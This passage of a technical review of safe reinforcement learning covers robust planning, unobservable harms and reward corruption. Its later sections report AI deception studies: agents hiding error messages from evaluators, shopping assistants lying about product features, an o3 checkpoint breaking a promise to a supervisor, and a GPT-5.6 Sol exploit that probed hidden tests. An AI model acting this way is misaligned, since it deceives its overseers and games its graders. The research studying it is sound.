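In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed penalizing an agent for losing access to states that it could still have reached if it had done nothing. For example, suppose a rover could still reach all 50 locations on a map if it stayed put, but only ten after driving into a crater. It would lose access to 80% of the locations by driving into the crater, and the penalty would be proportional to that loss. The designer does not have to list craters as bad. In 2020, Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a related penalty for changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals.

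These penalties protect options that the operators have not yet thought of using, which an ordinary reward cannot do. But the agent needs a model good enough to work out which states it could have reached, and it may have to make irreversible mistakes to learn one. The penalties also treat harmless irreversible changes as losses, such as drilling into a rock, which may be the purpose of the mission. And because the penalty is subtracted from the reward, a large enough reward can outweigh it.

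### Planning for the worst model

Bayesian methods need a probability for every possible environment, and designers may have no basis for choosing these probabilities. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, give the example of a car whose mass is known only to be between 950 and 1,050 kg, with no information about how likely each value is. They call this lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty and distinguish it from aleatoric uncertainty, the natural randomness that remains however much data the agent collects.

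A robust MDP replaces the single transition function with a set of them, called the uncertainty set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) interprets this as the set of all plausible models, for example all those consistent with past data. The agent looks for the policy with the best worst case:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{M\in\mathcal{M}}\;\mathbb{E}^{M}_\pi[G].$$

In a small example from Badings and colleagues, an action leads to one state with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8, and to another with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. Since the two probabilities must add up to 1, the first must be at least 0.6. Suppose the first state is worth 10 to a rover and the second nothing. The action's expected value is then between 6 and 8. A planner that used the middle value, 7, would prefer the action to a certain reward of 6.5, while a robust planner would take the 6.5 because the action could be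 worth only 6.

*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that finding the best worst-case policy is NP-hard for arbitrary uncertainty sets. Most work therefore assumes rectangularity, meaning that the worst case can differ independently for each state and action. A planner can then work backwards and choose the worst probabilities at each step. The assumption may be too pessimistic. If two slopes are made of the same sand, a rectangular model still allows one to be firm and the other soft.

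Because a robust POMDP has hidden states, it matters when the worst case is chosen. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) distinguishes static uncertainty, where an imaginary opponent fixes the unknown probabilities once, from dynamic uncertainty, where the opponent can change them at every step. In the two-button problem, the agent can guarantee an expected half of the attainable reward by tossing a coin if the opponent has to fix the world beforehand. The agent can't guarantee any reward if the opponent can choose after seeing which button it presses.

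Latha, Reji and colleagues prove in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2026) that rectangular robust POMDPs with dynamic uncertainty are equivalent to games between two players with limited information. After the agent acts, its opponent picks one of the extreme points of the uncertainty set, and it can produce any other model in the set by choosing among these points at random.

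Because of this equivalence, results about the difficulty of such games carry over. Even when the probabilities are uncertain, an algorithm can decide in exponential time whether the agent can avoid a set of states in every possible run, which is the kind of guarantee a shield gives. As in an ordinary POMDP, no algorithm can decide in general whether the agent can avoid those states with at least a given probability, such as 95%.

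In a second paper, *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026) extend the equivalence to reward and to any risk measure that depends only on the distribution of returns, including CVaR. For discounted reward, algorithms can approximate the best guaranteed value as closely as desired. But no algorithm can always decide whether the agent can guarantee an expected return, or a CVaR, above a given threshold.

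Practical methods make the problem smaller. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) notes that robust dynamic programming works only for small state spaces. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the real environment is one of a finite list and does not change. Its algorithm finds the environment in which the current policy does worst, adjusts the policy to do better there, and repeats.

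In one example, an agent has to cross a grid with an obstacle in one of three places. The agent cannot see its own position, but it can tell whether the obstacle is in its current row, and wind sometimes blows it south. Any policy made for one obstacle location hit the obstacle at least once on average when the obstacle was in at least one of the other places. The robust policy used a small memory to work out where the obstacle was, and its probability of a collision was at most about 2% in all three environments. The method can handle more than 100,000 environments, but it doesn't guarantee the best possible policy.

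All this trial and error takes place inside the models, so it causes no real harm. The protection covers only the environments on the list. Some uncertainty sets are also narrower than they appear. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026) allows each set of transition probabilities to shift by a fixed amount, but any outcome with zero probability in the original model stays at zero. If that model says that a rover moves forward with probability 0.8, slips with probability 0.2 and never falls, the worst case may make slipping more likely, but it still excludes falls.

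### What someone has to supply

Every method that keeps a learner safe from its first step onward relies on information obtained without the learner taking the risk itself.

| Method | What someone must supply | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shield | A list of all possible transitions | The list omits a danger |
| Bayes-adaptive planning | A prior that includes the true environment | A risk pays off on average |
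| Constraint of Moldovan and Abbeel | A prior over environments and a way to sense danger from a distance | Small risks recur at every step |
| Robust planning | A set of models that contains the true one | The truth lies outside the set |
| Asking a mentor | A safe mentor and comparable situations | A new danger looks familiar |

Learners for constrained problems need similar help. According to the 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues, two recent algorithms that guarantee compliance with initially unknown constraints have to start with a strictly safe policy, return to the start periodically, and observe the cost of each step. Simão's algorithm instead requires a simplified model of everything relevant to safety, which lets it begin cautiously and move towards higher reward without breaking the constraints. Simão considers this requirement reasonable because nobody should deploy a learner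 in a critical application without understanding its dangers. This is a fair point about known hazards, but it doesn't address what to do about unknown ones.

In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) accept that a learner without such information will make catastrophic mistakes, and aim only to stop it from making the same one twice. They store each catastrophic state-action pair in a table and prevent every agent that shares the table from repeating it. If one self-driving car in a fleet hits a dog that jumps into the road, the whole fleet can learn from the accident. In a simple test environment, their agents made fewer catastrophic mistakes and earned more reward than several standard safe learners.

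Even this modest goal requires a discrete environment, so that the same situation can recur, and enough memory to hold the table. The agent must also find out which action caused the catastrophe. In one example from Shperberg and colleagues, an agent enters a long chain of states in which every action leads one step closer to disaster. Forbidding the last action would not prevent the disaster, because the mistake was to enter the chain. They assume that the agent receives the correct label for each action, and suggest that a simulator or human investigators could supply it after an accident.

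## Rewards and harms that cannot be observed

Even a learner that only tries not to repeat its catastrophes has to find out when it has caused one. In the factory example from the first section, nobody inspects the faulty brake pads that a machine makes, so a learner receives no signal of the harm.

### A problem with no traps and no solution

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) shows that such a problem can be impossible to learn even if the learner knows the reward function and can reverse every action. In factory terms, suppose a machine has two settings. One makes good pads, for a reward of 1 per step, and the other makes faulty pads, for a reward of 0. The first step earns 0.5 regardless. Unlike the learner in the earlier two-button problem, which had only one choice, this learner can change the setting at every step. But it does not know which setting is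 which, and it always receives the same observation. The same actions therefore produce the same history in both possible worlds, so experience never helps.

One response is to replace the hidden reward with its expected value given the history, $\mathbb{E}[R(s)\mid h]$. This doesn't affect planning, because every policy keeps the same expected return. If the two worlds are equally likely, each step is worth 0.5 whatever the learner does, and with $\gamma=0.9$ every policy has an expected return of 5. An agent that knew the right setting would get $0.5+0.9+0.81+\dots=9.5$, so the learner's regret is 4.5. But if we also score the informed agent by the replacement reward, it gets 5 and the calculated regret is zero, although half the pads may still be faulty. Kosoy concludes that an analysis of learning must use the hidden reward itself.

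### Rewards that an experiment can measure

Kosoy instead assigns rewards to instrumental states, which differ only in ways the agent could detect. An instrumental state gives, for every sequence of actions, the probabilities of the observations that would follow. Two hidden states that lead to the same predictions count as one instrumental state and must have the same reward. The reward must also be continuous, and the reward of a mixture of states must be the average of their rewards, because no experiment could distinguish the mixture from a lottery over those states.

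Kosoy proves that for every such reward function, there is an experiment that eventually stops and whose average score equals the reward of the starting state. Suppose a stress test passes 90% of good pads and 20% of faulty ones. If a pass scores 8/7 and a failure −2/7, good pads average $0.9\times 8/7-0.1\times 2/7=1$ and faulty pads average 0. A single score is unreliable, so many tests are needed for the average to be close to the correct value.

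Experiments can be harmful. In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent uses levers to shape scrap metal inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to see the result, but opening the shutter makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the metal. The agent therefore has to learn by opening the shutter a few times, and then work with it closed.

Kosoy also proves a regret bound for these rewards, assuming that there are no traps, that experiments end within a bounded expected time, and that the agent sees the state, though it need not know the state's reward. For example, a robot that sorts balls by weight can see which are gold and which are silver without knowing which metal is heavier. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on average regret per step is proportional to the cube root of $1-\gamma$. When $1-\gamma$ becomes a thousand times smaller, the bound falls by a factor of 10, compared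 with about 32 for the square-root bound that applies to visible rewards.

Instrumental rewards leave out some outcomes that matter. For example, a bodyguard robot may have to block a bullet and be destroyed. It will receive no observations that depend on whether the person survives, so in the simplest treatment its reward is the same whether the person lives or dies. Kosoy notes that allowing unobservable rewards would solve this but would remove any guarantee that the agent can learn.

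### What the designer wants and what the agent receives

The machine's controller cannot observe the harm from a faulty brake pad, but a driver whose brakes fail can. A POMDP cannot represent this difference. If $R$ represents what the designer wants, the learner may never receive it. If $R$ represents the signal that the learner receives, the model leaves out what the designer wants. The observation function $Z$ covers only what the agent sees, not what the designer sees.

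Bowling and colleagues extend the Markov Reward Theorem to a designer who may observe more than the agent, a setting they call objective goals. The designer computes the reward from a separate stream of observations, applies the discount and sends the agent the result. An inspector who tested every pad could train the controller this way, even if the controller had no sensor. But if nobody tests the pads, the designer also sees the same history for good and faulty batches, so no reward in this setting can distinguish them.

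In 2017, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments. Each has a reward function that the agent receives and a hidden performance function that measures what the designer wants. In one environment, the agent earns reward for tomatoes that look watered, and it can step on a square that makes all of them look watered. The performance function counts only tomatoes that really have water. In another, the agent loses reward for taking a forbidden shortcut only when a supervisor is present, but the performance function penalises the shortcut every time. Two standard algorithms learned to earn high reward in such environments while performing badly. More training would not have helped, because the performance function never affects what the agent observes.

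Tom Everitt and colleagues studied a related problem the same year, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In their model, each state has a true reward and an observed reward, which may differ because a sensor is faulty or because the agent has tampered with it. They proved that, without further assumptions, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

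"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proposes optimising observed reward less hard. If 20 states show a high reward and the one with the highest is corrupt, an agent that maximises observed reward always goes to the corrupt state, while one that picks among the 20 at random goes there 5% of the time. The paper also suggests letting the agent learn about a state's reward from another source, such as a supervisor's report, so that the evidence doesn't all come from a sensor that the state may corrupt.

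Both papers used toy environments. Developers have since begun training language models on scores from people and automatic graders, which has made the gap between the reward signal and the intended goal a practical problem.

### An evaluator who sees only the log

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the signal comes from people who compare runs. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what happens when these people see only part of each run. The agent sees the full state, so the partial observability is on the evaluator's side instead of the agent's. The evaluator forms a belief about what happened and tends to prefer the run with the higher expected return under that belief. Standard training then maximises

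$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{evaluator}}[\,G \mid \text{what the evaluator saw}\,]\,\big],$$

which measures how good the runs look.

In one example, an agent has installed a graphics driver and can then install CUDA, a software toolkit. The evaluator sees only a log. A run is worth 1 if the agent stops after the driver, 11 if CUDA installs successfully and −4 if the installation fails. The agent can also keep error messages out of the log, and a failure hidden this way is worth −5. A log that ends after the driver may therefore mean either that the agent stopped or that it hid a failure.

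If the evaluator considers these equally likely, such a log looks worth $0.5\times 1+0.5\times(-5)=-2$. If half of all installations succeed, hiding errors looks worth $0.5\times 11+0.5\times(-2)=4.5$. The table compares this evaluator with a more suspicious one, who assigns a hidden failure a probability of 0.9 and works in a setting where only 10% of installations succeed.

| Choice after the driver | True return, 50% succeed | Apparent return | True return, 10% succeed | Apparent return, suspicious evaluator |
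|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

When half of installations succeed, the agent should log errors, but hiding them looks better to the evaluator. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the agent improves its apparent return by making the evaluator overestimate it. Training would favour logging errors only if the evaluator thought the probability of a hidden failure was above 5/6. When only 10% of installations succeed, the agent should stop, but an evaluator that suspicious would take the short log as a sign of a hidden failure. Training therefore favours attempting an installation that will probably fail and logging the failure. This is overjustification, where the agent gives up true return so that the evaluator will not underestimate it.

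Lang and colleagues prove that, when observations are deterministic and feedback is unlimited, the policy that looks best must show at least one of these two faults if it looks better than every truly optimal policy.

Developers who know the evaluator's belief can correct for it when they infer the reward. In four small tests where standard training chose the wrong policy, this correction found the right policy in three of them, once by luck. It failed when half of installations succeeded, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Developers can infer only the average value of these two kinds of success from the feedback, so a reward that greatly overvalues success with suppressed errors fits the feedback equally well. A follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), suggests training the reward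 model only on what the evaluator saw. Whether the reward model would then score complete runs correctly depends on how it generalises.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) observed a similar problem in shopping assistants that they trained on ratings from simulated customers. Only the assistant could see each product's features. A purchase had a utility of −1 if the product lacked the feature the customer needed. When customers rated the conversation immediately, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. One assistant claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

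Liang and colleagues then simulated the purchase and its outcome before asking for a rating. Satisfaction and true utility now rose together, and a study with human participants also favoured this method. The method requires a simulator whose predictions the assistant cannot influence, and an outcome that the customer would notice. A customer would soon notice the wrong screen resolution but might not notice a faulty brake pad for years.

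### Models that side with the grader

One model may do what its developers intend, and another may do whatever its grader, the process that scores it, rewards. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, the two models produce the same outputs and earn the same rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to tell them apart by changing what a model has learned about its grader.

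They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards some feature $f$ and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, that prefers the opposite. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. With $G$ for the grader and $D$ for the other authority, they measured

$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f).$$

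A positive gap means that the model follows the grader when the authorities conflict. The documents need to include this conflict. If they covered only the grader, a model that served users might adopt the feature because it inferred that users wanted it too.

Højmark and colleagues tested four checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. They began with coding style choices that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. The grader gap grew during training, while the gaps between other authorities changed much less.

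The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also reports a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each condition, the documents described leaders whose preference was the opposite of the grader's.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
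|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

When the grader rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint kept its promise more often than the early one. A developer who tested only that condition would have concluded that training had made the model more honest. The model's behaviour also fits the POMDP objective, because if $R$ is the grader's score, a policy that follows the grader against its developers' wishes is maximising $J(\pi)$.

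Højmark and colleagues tested their measure on models with known tendencies. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tests. This version's average grader gap on one style feature was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. The measure also usually identified which authority a model had been trained to please, but a model trained to please users slightly favored the grader on three of four tests.

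The evidence that this tendency grows with training comes from a single run and mostly short tasks, and fine-tuning on the documents may have changed the models in other ways. The results also do not show whether a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. But Everitt and colleagues' concern about agents that corrupt their own reward is no longer hypothetical. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite.

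### Adding a monitor

One remedy is to add a monitor that sees more than the grader does. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) uses a language model to read the whole run and report deception, and a verifier to check the report. The agent receives $R_{\text{obs}}-\lambda V$, where $V$ is the verifier's score. In the CUDA example with a 50% success rate, suppose $V$ is 1 when the agent has hidden a failure and 0 otherwise. Hiding errors is then worth $4.5-0.5\lambda$ to the agent, so honest logging is better once $\lambda$ exceeds 2.

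Li and colleagues prove that the agent does not deceive in any equilibrium of this game if three conditions hold. At least one truly optimal policy must be honest, the penalty must outweigh whatever the agent gains from the evaluator's errors, and the verifier's errors must be smaller than half the score for a correct report. In experiments with small language models, the method reduced deception in role-playing tasks by 26% more than the strongest alternative. But the monitor needs access to everything that matters. It can catch a suppressed error message because the command is part of the run, but it can't catch a faulty brake pad that appears nowhere in the controller's record.

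### Seeing the state only during training

Sometimes designers can observe harm during training but not afterwards. A factory can inspect every pad during a trial period, and designers can read the full state of a simulator. *PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses such privileged information to train simulated robots to avoid hazards using a camera. During training, the networks that predict reward, cost and long-term value receive the hidden information, while the network that chooses actions receives only images. The system also trains its summary of the images to resemble a summary that includes the hidden information. After training, the robot uses only the image-based parts.

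Huang and colleagues justify this with a variant of the CPOMDP in which the value of a belief is $\sum_s b(s)V^*(s)$. They prove that this is never lower than the belief's ordinary value, and conclude that privileged information leads to better policies. However, $V^*(s)$ is the value for an agent that sees the state. In the tiger problem, that agent would earn 10 with its first action wherever the tiger was, so averaging over the belief also gives 10 for that action. An agent that has to listen first cannot do as well, so the theorem does not show that the deployed policy improves. Huang and colleagues also infer that an ordinary CPOMDP underestimates risk, but for any fixed policy that acts on observations, the expected cost is the same whether or not the critic sees the state.

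The experiments are better evidence. In Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, the robots incurred almost no safety cost and earned more reward than those of SafeDreamer, a similar system without privileged information. On a second benchmark, Huang and colleagues report a 136% improvement in performance, with 28% more training time than SafeDreamer. Most of the benefit came from matching the two summaries. Giving the hidden information only to the networks that predict reward, cost and value helped little, although the theorem is about value estimates. Some other ways of using privileged information made robots perform worse than SafeDreamer, and on certain tasks this information did not help.

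This approach also requires that the agent can observe some sign of the harm after training. A controller trained with inspection results could learn that a certain vibration means faulty pads. If the readings are the same for good and faulty pads, the controller can learn which setting was best during the trial, but it will not detect a part that wears out later.

### Uncertainty about the reward

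A designer can also leave the agent uncertain about what people want. The unknown preference becomes part of the hidden state, and asking a question becomes an action whose answer is an observation. Suppose a rover receives a reward of 10 for drilling into a rock formation if its operators do not mind and −20 if they do, and it assigns a probability of 0.3 to the case where they mind. Drilling at once has an expected value of $0.7\times 10-0.3\times 20=1$. Asking first reduces the reward by 1 but lets the rover drill only with permission, for an expected value of $0.7\times 10-1=6$. The rover therefore asks. Asking has a higher expected value than drilling at once whenever the probability that the operators mind is above 0.05.

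*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016), makes the human a second decision-maker. The human and the robot share one reward function, but only the human knows it. The robot learns from the human's actions, and the human can choose actions that teach it. Finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a POMDP whose hidden state includes the unknown reward, so POMDPs can represent this kind of cooperation.

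The robot still needs a model of how a person's behaviour depends on what they want. Lang and colleagues point out that a wrong model can lead to wrong conclusions about the reward, and a learner cannot infer both the model and the person's values from behaviour without further assumptions. Suppose the rover lists its drilling plan in a daily log, and its model gives operators who mind a 90% chance of objecting. If nobody objects, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that they mind from 0.3 to about 0.04. That is below 0.05, so the rover drills without asking. But if the operators never saw that page of the log, their silence is not evidence that they don't mind.
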